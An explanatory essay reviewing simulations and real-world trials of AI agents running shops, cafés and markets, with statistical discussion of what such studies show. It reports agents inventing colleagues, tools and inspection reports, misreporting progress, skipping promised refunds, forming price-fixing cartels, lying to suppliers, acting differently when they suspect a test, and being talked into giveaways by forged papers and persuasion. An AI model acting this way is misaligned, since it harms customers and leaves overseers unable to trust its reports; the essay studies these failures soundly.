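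Agents in all seven towns that were still running recognised the first attack and warned one another. Some still went on using the malicious material or saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information, and one tried to open the link again about 46 hours after the attack had ended. Memory can therefore preserve mistakes as well as lessons. An experiment like the one in Pokhara would not show this, because nobody was trying to deceive the agents there.

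The forged memo had economic consequences. Inc. Russia reports that no town verified the memo before its agents began to act on it. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini town passed a law to preserve its legacy, and in the following five days it abolished its central bank. Some DeepSeek agents did check the memo and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false story kept circulating. In one town, a group of agents kept trying to contact people outside the simulation despite restrictions.

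The Grok town again ended on the fourth day, after all ten agents had run out of energy. This result is the closest to a repeat across the two editions, since the town ended before the attacks reached it. Other patterns changed. In the first mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 91% of the violations that the paper attributes to individual agents, whereas in the second mixed town, Grok agents committed violent or illegal acts more often than the others. A ranking of model families by behaviour may therefore not hold after the next release.

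### Ninety-one runs and a few good stories

The stories from Emergence World are better known than any result from Pokhara. The best known is about Mira, an agent that voted for its own removal. Emergence described this as the first recorded case of an AI agent choosing to end itself. One such vote proves that this can happen, but the researchers would need to run more towns to find out how often it happens or whether the model made it more likely.

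Ten agents in one town aren't ten independent observations, because they react to one another. In the Grok town, one agent punched another, which hit back within the same minute, and by the end of the day five agents had committed violations. If the first punch hadn't happened when it did, the whole run might have gone differently. With only one run per model, researchers can't distinguish the effects of such chance events from the model's general tendencies.

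Akkil and colleagues report that they ran each setting of the first edition several times and that the overall outcome stayed the same, which makes the survival results more credible. They don't say how many times. If Claude and Grok had three runs each, and every Claude town survived and every Grok town died, a split that clean would arise by chance one time in ten. With four runs each, it would arise one time in 35. In the second edition each town ran only once, and its authors warn that it can't show how often any behaviour occurs.

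Regmi and colleagues have much better statistics than Emergence World, but less could happen in their town. They planned 30 runs per condition and completed nine, but they committed to their hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance. They excluded one run because 56 tourists arrived when the rule required at least 56.5. Their results therefore support a causal claim about the effect of replacing one model with another in this software, while Emergence World is better for finding behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

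Both teams work for companies and have released data. Emergence AI offers its prompts and the logs of the published runs, so outsiders could check the crime count in the mixed town. Regmi and colleagues, who work at Karela Technologies, have published every transaction from their 91 accepted runs but not the platform. Outsiders can use the transactions to check whether agent-owned businesses behaved differently from the rest, but without the platform they can't fix the conversations and rerun the town.

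## Trials with real money and real customers

Since early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs have let AI agents run small businesses with real stock and real customers. Some of these customers forge documents or argue at length for discounts, unlike the simulated customers in the vending benchmarks, who buy according to a formula. People still carry the goods and approve many of the payments, so it is harder than in a simulation to tell which results are due to the agent.

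### A month in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. It chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, so only the customers' side of the business was fully real.

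The shop lost money, partly through poor bargaining. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. When employees started a craze for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that employees were almost its only customers, it announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

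On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded an imaginary meeting in which security explained its behaviour as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. Backlund and Petersson's simulated agents also went off task after misunderstandings, but they rarely recovered.

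### A chief executive on the same model

The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, expanded to New York and London and largely stopped having weeks with a loss. It had a customer database, could see what it had paid for each item, and could collect money before placing an order. Anthropic changed the model, tools and prompts in the same period, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The company considers one of the most useful changes to be the requirement that Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering a request.

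Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash with the title of CEO. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which give up the whole price. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

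Anthropic suspects that the business may have become profitable despite its CEO, Cash, and notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. A third agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful. It had its own tools and a separate job, while Cash mostly gave a second opinion from the same model that had produced the first.

Neither the manager nor the shopkeeper could be relied on to follow the law. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered a staff member $10 an hour to work as a security guard. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum.

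### Customers who test the limits

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Agents running on six language models served more than 500 people and took over $14,000 in sales, about $2,000 per machine. None made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened. The business name "Vendings and Stuff" appears in both this report and Project Vend's, so their findings overlap and aren't independent evidence.

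One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a happy hour in which everything cost a dollar, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. It also sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent eventually asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled orders. In another case, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to approve every purchase.

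The agents also invented facts to satisfy whoever was asking. A GPT-5 agent claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart, and when an Andon Labs employee doubted this, the agent supplied the tool's name and list of inputs. An agent on the small open model gpt-oss-20b named four members of a pricing team that didn't exist, and produced a safety report for an inspection of which there was no record. Nearly all the deception Andon Labs saw was of this kind. It saw no agent resist being shut down, and in months of joint work no agent tried to overrule its CEO.

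Staff at the companies that hosted the machines enjoyed trying to fool them, often several times a day. Anthropic and Andon Labs made such attempts the purpose of the next trial, held in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* in late 2025. To Vima carries the account of Joanna Stern, the reporter who hosted the machine for three weeks. She took in deliveries, filled the shelves and logged the stock herself. The kiosk had no sensors or locks, so it relied on customers to pay honestly.

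The first version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, resisted persuasion while only a few colleagues could message it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined. One spent hours and more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a day of free goods. After another cited a made-up company rule, it set all its prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, gave them all away, and was at one point more than $1,000 in debt.

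After a week the organisers switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash. The pair refused discounts until a reporter presented forged papers in which a board of directors suspended the CEO's powers and all sales for profit. Cash accepted the papers after discussing them with Claudius, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent had lost track of its goals as the conversation filled its context window. Logan Graham of Anthropic added that the model had fewer safeguards than the public version, which makes the result a poor guide to how that version would have performed.

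In a later test, Fortune (2026) had about 25 of its staff try out a newer agent, Vendo, which refused a forged letter and requests for illegal goods. Forged documents had been the most successful trick against the *Journal*'s machine, so refusing one is real progress. But Fortune had far fewer testers than the *Journal*, and Andon Labs had had half a year to learn from the earlier attacks.

### A shop with human employees

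When Andon Labs announced its next project, it wrote that vending machines had become too easy for leading models, according to Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by an agent called Luna. Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet* reports that Luna runs on Claude models and received $100,000, internet access and a company card. Luna chose the stock, found contractors and advertised for staff. Inc. Russia reports that about a hundred people applied and that Luna interviewed 20 of them by video call for 5 to 15 minutes each. Luna did not volunteer that it was an AI, but it said so when an applicant asked why its camera was off.

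KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 of the budget was left after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the fees for running the model were about the same. Luna's high prices probably hurt sales, since it charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

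These figures probably understate the loss. If the account began with $100,000, received $20,000 and ended with $60,000, it paid out about $60,000. Rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 for five months. Rent and model fees together come to $57,500, which would leave $2,500 for all the stock, the decorating and the wages of two full-time employees, so Andon Labs must have paid some of the costs from elsewhere. The shop took in about $130 a day. Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even, according to BZH, a Ukrainian news site retelling a Bloomberg report.

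The employees' contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Luna is a friendly and lenient manager. However, etailment reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees looked after their own rights.

In August 2026 Luna became known as the first AI manager to dismiss a human. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. According to Dagens PS, Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to look up the policy and judge whether the employee still suited the job. People then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The people who noticed Luna's lapse had thus also asked a question that pointed towards dismissal, so the decision was less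 independent than the headline suggests. Luna's main failure was forgetting the policy, and Lukas Petersson thinks a human manager would have acted much earlier.

### A café that stopped serving food

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened its second business with staff, a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Mona initially ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the company's own account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week, though the kitchen had no stove, and later ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

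One barista told the news agency AFP that his pay was good, but that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports his account and a figure of 50 to 80 customers a day, many of them curious about the manager. Many Swedish firms ask for BankID, a digital proof of identity that only a person can hold, and no simulator in these studies includes this obstacle. Inc. Russia reports that Mona therefore signed a three-year electricity contract with a supplier that didn't ask for BankID, instead of looking for the cheapest.

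Under Gemini, the café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. Andon Labs then moved Mona to GPT-5.5, which cut back the orders, apparently too far. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona had thrown away unsold pastries in the summer and stopped ordering fresh food, leaving a packaged chocolate ball as the only thing to eat. Groups came in at lunchtime, found nothing and left.

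By November, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many days, the fees for running Mona matched or exceeded the takings. The empty display case would probably explain much of this, but the novelty had also worn off, and the café had changed models in between. These causes can't be separated because there was only one café and no comparison.

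It is uncertain how much of the work the agents do alone in both businesses. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice on Andon Market's website, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and takes harder questions to "the Board". The post answers a reader who had asked for logs showing which decisions humans made. Agents have invented colleagues and inspection reports, so an agent's own description of its independence cannot replace those logs.

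### Sixty-nine people and their agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports on a week-long market in December 2025 in which agents traded on behalf of people instead of running a business. The market was for the belongings of 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without asking anyone for approval. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners exchanged the goods.

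Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Opus or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
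| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so the better model gained sellers, or saved buyers, about 12 or 13% of the price. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Instructions mattered less than the choice of model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices, and buyers who gave the same instruction paid no less.

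Participants hardly seemed to notice which model they had. On a scale where 4 is even-handed, they rated the fairness of deals at an average of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer the same model for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

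People's rankings of what they got also reflect more than price. Someone who wanted a bicycle might prefer the run in which they got one, even if they overpaid by three dollars. Nobody was worse off for having Haiku, because Anthropic carried out only the deals from one of the all-Opus runs. The price gap is fairly well established for these two models, but testing the claim that losers won't notice would require a larger trial in which they lose real money.

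### Start-ups and merchandise

In some smaller trials, agents had less help and achieved less. In 2025 Evan Ratliff staffed his start-up, HurumoAI, with AI agents. They reported progress on work that nobody had done and had trouble managing a human intern. The company had no revenue when Ratliff's experience became public. Invented progress is harder to catch in a company like this than in a shop, where someone can check a stock report against the shelves.

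The AI Village is a project in which several agents, each with its own computer, pursue shared or competing goals while the public watches. In 2025 its agents opened online merchandise stores and competed for profit. Spectators could buy from the stores, so any sales are weak evidence that the agents could find customers who weren't already following them. In another small test, the organisers told agents that they had to earn money to survive, and the agents earned nothing. The *OpenLife* agents, with twelve weeks and real budgets, did only slightly better, so threatening an agent's survival isn't enough to produce a business.

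### Which failures appear where

The table compares these trials with the simulations described earlier.

| Failure | In simulation | In the field |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bargaining | Weaker models sign contracts at a loss | Metal cubes priced below cost; Haiku's worse prices |
| Invented facts | Invented quotes from rival suppliers | Invented payment account, staff and progress reports |
| Poor stock control | Nearly empty vending machines | Eggs without a stove; a café without fresh food |
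| Manipulation by customers | Not in the vending tests | Forged papers, false identities, long persuasion |
| Barriers to non-humans | Absent | BankID, phone checks, blocked or banned accounts |
| Unrecorded human work | Absent, or charged at a set fee | Stocking, approvals, permits, legal checks |
| Sustained cartels | In several games of Vending-Bench Arena | None reported |

Agents in the vending simulations lied to suppliers to get lower prices, while agents in the field mostly lied to please customers or colleagues, often at the business's expense. The setting may explain this difference, because real customers keep asking, while simulated suppliers can be cheated without risk. But training could explain it just as well, because the field agents that lied ran mostly on models from 2025, and the simulated agents that lied ran mostly on newer ones. According to etailment, Petersson notes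 that more ruthless models earned more in Andon Labs' tests. If businesses choose models by profit, lying to get lower prices may spread to the field.

The failures seen only in field trials mostly reflect what designers left out of their simulators. *Magentic Marketplace* included dishonest businesses, and a designer could similarly add a manipulative customer to a vending simulation. However, a scripted customer would probably be less inventive than the 70 journalists were.

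Costs are harder to reproduce. A simulated year in *Vending-Bench 2* costs $810 in model fees with GPT-6 Astra, whereas Luna's fees came to about $20,000 in five months. An agent running a real shop has to process messages from staff, camera images and websites, and nobody summarises the day for it in a morning report. A model's profit in the simulator may therefore be a poor guide to whether it could pay for itself.

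The newer trials reduced some of the earlier failures but added others. Vendo resisted the kind of forgery that had worked on Seymour Cash, and the regular losses in Project Vend largely stopped. The shop and the café had problems that don't arise with a vending machine, such as night-time messages, forgotten leave and missed labour rules, and neither has made a profit.

No trial has tested whether cartels form outside the simulator. Claudius, Luna and Mona had no AI competitors selling the same goods to the same people. Project Deal had many sellers, but they mostly sold one-off second-hand items over a single week, so they had little opportunity to fix prices. A proper test would need rival agents to sell the same products for months and to write to one another freely. It would be difficult to run lawfully, because real customers would pay the cartel's prices if one formed.

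## What a simulation can establish and how to check it

Agents formed cartels in several games of Vending-Bench Arena, but that alone is not enough to predict cartels among real shops. A simulation can support claims of different strengths, and the stronger claims need different kinds of evidence. The table lists four claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
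| Existence: this can happen | An agent proposes fixing prices although nobody told it to | One run, with its full logs and prompt |
| Cause: this design choice produces it here | A different model makes a simulated town poorer | Many matched runs that differ in one respect |
| Rate: it happens this often | A model forms cartels in 75% of games | Many runs, sampled from all the prompts, rivals and markets that the rate should cover |
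| Forecast: it will happen in the real economy | Shops run by AI agents will fix prices | Field results that match predictions made in advance |

A single case can show that a model does something, which refutes any assurance that it never does. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents its examples of models sabotaging code and assisting fraud as case studies, which suit this kind of claim. Researchers must still check that the prompt did not ask for the behaviour and that the ledger shows it took place, since agents also talk about deals they never carry out.

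Showing that agents don't do something is harder than showing that they do. In a 2026 talk, Petersson described what happened when Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the opening hours of its Stockholm café. The agent concluded that the hours were ideal because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time. Researchers would make the same mistake if they gave agents no way to sign contracts and then concluded that agents have no interest in contracts.

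Good evidence for one of these claims may not support another. The matched runs in Pokhara are strong evidence that changing the model changed that town's economy, but they don't show how often agents elsewhere would behave the same way. The field trials took place in the real economy, but they rarely show what caused a result.

### Nine cartels against four

In Andon Labs' internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, measures how surprising this gap would be if the choice of model made no difference. In that case, the 13 runs with cartels would be scattered at random among the 24. There are 2,496,144 ways to pick 13 runs out of 24, and the number of ways that put at least 9 of them among Fable 5's 12 runs is:

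C(12,9)·C(12,4) + C(12,10)·C(12,3) + C(12,11)·C(12,2) + C(12,12)·C(12,1) = 124,224

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Dividing one number by the other gives 0.0498. Equally uneven splits in the other direction are just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.10. The difference is suggestive, but chance alone would produce one at least this large about one time in ten.

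With so few runs, a single result can change whether the difference is statistically significant. A tenth cartel for Fable 5 would have lowered the p-value to 0.04, while only eight would have raised it to 0.22. A researcher who had predicted the direction in advance could use the one-sided value of 0.0498, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Andon Labs had some reason to predict it, because Fable 5 had already initiated every cartel in the five Arena games. But such a prediction is only convincing if it is written down before the runs. If the true rates are 75% and 33%, a study would need about 25 runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

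The rates are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 43% to 95% for Fable 5 and 10% to 65% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four games together without forming a cartel, but this is weak evidence that they don't collude. A group that formed cartels in half its games would still go four games without one about 6% of the time.

Large numbers of agents or messages can make a study look more precise than it is, because results from the same world are correlated. Survey statisticians use a standard formula for this problem, in which n agents with an average correlation of ρ (rho) are worth only this many independent ones:

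n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In a town of 100 agents, a correlation of 0.1 between agents reduces the effective number of independent observations to about 9. Adding more agents could never raise it above 10, whereas a second independent town would double it. Regmi and colleagues recorded 2.44 million decisions, but they correctly count runs when comparing conditions. Most comparisons had six to nine runs per condition.

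### Other explanations for a result

Even a reliable difference between two models can be hard to explain, because a new version changes many things at once. Opus 4.8 did so much worse than Opus 4.7 in the vending test that Andon Labs first suspected a fault in the benchmark. According to Petersson, Anthropic's documentation then showed that the company had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills. Opus 4.8 was also more honest with suppliers, but the comparison can't show what honesty costs a business, because the change in training may also have hurt the model's results.

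The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the Arena prompt threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Petersson says that the vending simulation creates incentives without pushing agents towards misconduct. That is fair in that nobody tells them to collude, but a threat of shutdown is stronger pressure than most shop managers face. Running the same games with and without the threat, and with several wordings of the goal, would show how much of the collusion depends on the prompt. If cartels appeared with only one wording in ten, the simulation would still show that agents can form them, but any rate would apply only to that wording.

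Models' training text also includes a lot of economics. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, warn that a model may reproduce events or social networks from that text instead of generating them from the interactions in the simulation. A market that settles at the price predicted by textbook theory is therefore poor independent evidence for the theory. Similarly, lending or cartels among agents are poor evidence that the agents invented these practices. Newer models' training text may even include accounts of earlier Vending-Bench games and the tricks that worked in them.

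That agents may be copying strategies from their training texts matters less for governance than it might seem, since agents in real shops will have been trained on the same texts. But it does affect how well a result will carry over to unfamiliar conditions. One test is to replace familiar words with neutral symbols, as Zhang and Shang did. A stricter test would be a market where the textbook strategy loses money, for example because customers leave for good when prices rise together. An agent that still proposed a cartel there would be following its training texts rather than the incentives.

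Designers can also build in a result by accident, as with the failed conversations in Pokhara. Small trial runs don't always reveal such faults. While preparing gpt-oss-20b for their town, Regmi and colleagues found that the software had garbled the names of 16 to 35% of commands. The success rate had been 100% in an early test with only three commands and no randomness in the model's output. They now recommend testing by replaying requests recorded from full runs. Lee and colleagues expect larger populations to cause similar problems. A rule for taking turns may work with a few agents but break down when many of them flood the channel to get in first.

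Selective quotation is a further risk, because five runs of the vending test produce up to 30,000 messages and readers see only a few of them. In one passage that Petersson showed in his talk, Opus 4.6 decides whether to send a customer a promised $3.50 refund. It decides not to pay, calls that dishonest, decides to skip the refund anyway, decides to send it, and then reconsiders. The model could look honest or dishonest depending on which sentence is quoted. Claude World reports that the same model, in its own review of the year, listed unpaid refunds among its winning strategies and credited them with saving hundreds of dollars. That supports the harsher reading, but the record of payments is better evidence than either the passage or the review.

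The remedy is to define the behaviour before reading the logs, count it in every run and publish the total number of runs. Committing to a plan in advance also helps, but researchers don't always keep to it. Regmi and colleagues planned to vary the number of agents and how far each could see, but they varied the model, the memory and the layout instead, and they disclose the change. The effect of the model is too consistent for the change of plan to explain, but it would be more convincing if a second team had predicted it and then found it.

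### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it believes it is being tested, and the direction of the change can't be assumed. Fable 5 cited the fact that customers were simulated as a reason to skip a refund, and Opus 4.8 justified a price agreement by noting what the simulation allowed. In both cases awareness seems to have made behaviour worse, since nobody real would be harmed. But a model can also behave better than it would in a real shop because it expects an examiner to read its messages or a hidden penalty for breaking the rules. Andon Labs saw Opus 4.8 reason about what punishments the simulation might contain. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulated fights over energy, telling GPT-4o that it was playing a simulation game sharply reduced its attacks.

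A simple equation shows how much this uncertainty matters. Let a be the share of runs in which the model believes that it is in a test. The rate that researchers observe is then:

R = a·R(test) + (1 − a)·R(real)

R(test) is the rate of misconduct in those runs, and R(real) is the rate in runs where the model believes the situation is real. Suppose a model forms cartels in 75% of runs and suspects a test in 80% of them. If it never colluded when it thought the situation was real, it must have colluded in about 94% of the runs where it suspected a test. If it always colluded when it thought the situation was real, that figure would be about 69%. Both cases fit the observed rate, so researchers can't use it to infer R(real), which is what a shop owner would want to know. Researchers don't know a either, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

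Petersson doubts that models can reliably tell a game from real life, so their awareness of being tested doesn't reassure him. Misconduct in a simulation could carry over to real customers if models can't tell the difference. If they can, neither their misconduct nor their good behaviour, including Opus 5.5's repeated refusals to collude, reliably predicts what they would do in a real business.

TechFeed contrasts Opus 5's conduct in Arena, where it broke 11 agreements, with Anthropic's statement that it had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models. The two are compatible because an overall rate averages many situations. Suppose an audit has 1,000 scenarios, 20 of which involve competing businesses. A model that deceives in all 20 and in 1% of the rest has an overall rate of about 3%. A model that deceives in 4% of scenarios of every kind has a worse overall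 rate, even though it deceives far less often in the business scenarios.

Awareness of being tested could also explain the contrast. Opus 5 may have recognised Anthropic's tests and behaved better in them, or it may have treated Arena as a game. The two results alone can't show whether either happened. Anthropic's claim compares Opus 5 with its other models, so running all of them in Arena against the same opponents would be a more direct check.

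Andon Labs is trying to make its tests harder to recognise as tests by starting them from a real business's records. The company also runs radio stations with AI presenters, and in June 2026 the one that used Gemini played a listener's request for "Erika", a marching song of the Nazi-era German army. One broadcast can't show how often this would happen, which Petersson calls the "N=1 problem". The team therefore copied the station with its whole history, repeated the request and simulated what followed, 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused.

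This cleverly turns an anecdote into a rate, but only for that one request at that one moment. Even after 25 refusals in a row, the true rate of agreement could be as high as about 11%. Petersson reports that models in copied environments seem much less aware of the simulation, especially in the first few turns. Those turns are enough to test a song request, but a cartel takes months to develop, and by then most of the agent's customers and rivals would be simulated again. When he asked a copy of the San Francisco shop's agent whether it was in a simulation, it replied that it ran a real shop. But that answer matches everything in its records, and an agent that suspected a test might say the same.

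### Copies of people, or agents in their own right

Many criticisms of these simulations assume that the agents stand in for people. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate human social behaviour. As a main test, 12 studies had people or language models judge whether the behaviour was convincing, 14 checked whether it resembled well-known social patterns, and only 12 compared it with human data (some studies used more than one method). Larooij and Törnberg conclude that even the most rigorous studies fail to demonstrate operational validity, which requires a model's output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose.

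Resembling a known pattern is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate. One study in the review reproduced herd behaviour on Reddit, where an early like or dislike influences later votes, but the effect was stronger among agents than among people, so a policy based on that simulation would have the right direction but the wrong size. Larooij and Törnberg also argue that language models worsen an old problem, which is that several mechanisms can produce the same overall pattern. Researchers can read the rules of a traditional agent, but nobody can fully trace why a language model gave a particular answer.

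Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They cite a test on 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the effects, after a correction for measurement error, compared with 84% for laypeople. The advantage is modest, and the test has no separate figure for the results that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful. Anthis and colleagues name five problems they consider solvable: too little variety between simulated people, bias against particular groups, a tendency to please the user, reasoning unlike a human's, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations.

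The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Anthis and colleagues recommend using simulations now for pilot and exploratory studies. Before anyone relies on simulations for more than that, they want them tested on data the model can't have seen. Larooij and Törnberg would hardly object to that. The two sides differ mainly about the future. Anthis and colleagues expect better models to solve many of the problems, while Larooij and Törnberg think more complex models will be harder to understand.

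Both papers are about simulating humans, and Larooij and Törnberg excluded studies that don't aim at human likeness. For studies of AI agents as economic actors, the objection about hidden mechanisms still applies but the demand for human data mostly doesn't, so researchers have no obvious standard to check their results against. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) notes that simulations of new social phenomena often have no benchmark data or human baseline.

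Lee and colleagues set four conditions for a society of AI agents: individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy and scale. Studies of such societies can be checked against these conditions. The objectives need not differ, so traders that all want profit meet the first condition if each would pursue its own profit even against the group's interests. Conventional trading programs are not autonomous, because their owners wrote the strategies. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is large enough, but readers cannot tell from its public posts whether an agent or its user decided what to write.

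Lee and colleagues want researchers to make each condition an adjustable setting, for instance by measuring autonomy as the number of actions available to an agent. They don't say how many agents or how much autonomy is enough, so two researchers could disagree about whether the 100 agents in Pokhara form a society. The conditions matter only for claims about societies. Three agents are too few to form a society, but they can still fix prices and overcharge their customers.

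### Checking the world around the agent

A simulation of AI agents can use the same model that a business would use, so only the agent's surroundings have to be simulated. The agent must still have the same model version, prompt, tools and spending limits as the one the business would use. For example, the model that gave away the *Wall Street Journal*'s inventory had fewer safeguards than the public version.

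It is most important to check the features of the environment that determine whether misconduct is profitable. In the earlier example of three machines selling 90 bottles a day, an agent gained $38.10 on the first day by undercutting its partners by one cent, because every customer switched to the cheapest machine. Real customers would barely notice a one-cent difference. If only one in ten of the rivals' customers switched, the agent would sell 36 bottles instead of 30 and gain just $3.54. Undercutting would be much less tempting, so cartels might last longer on a real street than they do in Arena. Researchers should measure how real customers respond to small price differences before drawing conclusions about how stable a cartel would be.

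Penalties need the same treatment. TechRepublic argues that Arena's passive management resembles a common weakness in companies. The comparison is plausible for complaints inside a firm, but less so for price-fixing, because competitors, customers and the authorities can act against it.

Accurate records are also necessary. Regmi and colleagues calculated every headline number twice with separate programs, and present this as their answer to Larooij and Törnberg. This protects against errors in the accounts, but it doesn't show that the simulated town resembles a real economy.

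The best way to test a forecast is to make it before the outcome is known. Anthis and colleagues encourage researchers to register a simulation's predictions in advance, alongside those of human experts. Andon Labs could do this the next time it changes the model that runs its café. It could run the new model on a copy of the café's records, publish the simulation's predictions of orders, waste and sales for the next three months, and ask a few experienced café managers for their own estimates. One café is a small sample, but its results could show that the simulation's predictions were wrong.

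## Testing rules inside a simulation

To predict a real café's sales, a simulation needs customers who behave like real ones. It can be less realistic when it compares two rules, because errors that distort both versions of the simulated world in the same way may cancel out. Chupilkin relied on this when he compared market rules, as did Zhang and Shang when they compared allocators with figureheads.

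Testing a rule in a simulation requires many matched runs that differ only in that rule. Researchers then check whether agents adapt to it. If a platform limits each payment to $100, for example, an agent may learn to split a $500 purchase into five payments, and a short test would miss this. Lee and colleagues warn that very strict rules can suppress the behaviour under study, and that results are hard to interpret when agents get round a rule.

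Researchers also need to choose the measure of success carefully, because a rule that punishes one visible sign of misconduct will probably make that sign rarer whether or not it reduces the harm.

### Taxes chosen by a language model

Economists have formulas for the tax rates that maximise a society's welfare, so a simulated tax planner has something to beat. In 2001 Emmanuel Saez published the best known of these. For the top bracket, it gives the rate as:

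τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e)

Here τ is the tax on each extra dollar, and G is the value society places on another dollar for top earners, relative to the average person. The number a describes how far top incomes extend above the threshold, and is 2 if top earners make twice the threshold on average. The elasticity e is the percentage by which top earners raise their income when the share they keep of an extra dollar rises by 1%. If G is 0 and a is 2, the best rate is 67% for an elasticity of 0.25 and 50% for an elasticity of 0.5. The best rate therefore depends heavily on how people respond to taxes, and their response may change when the rates do.

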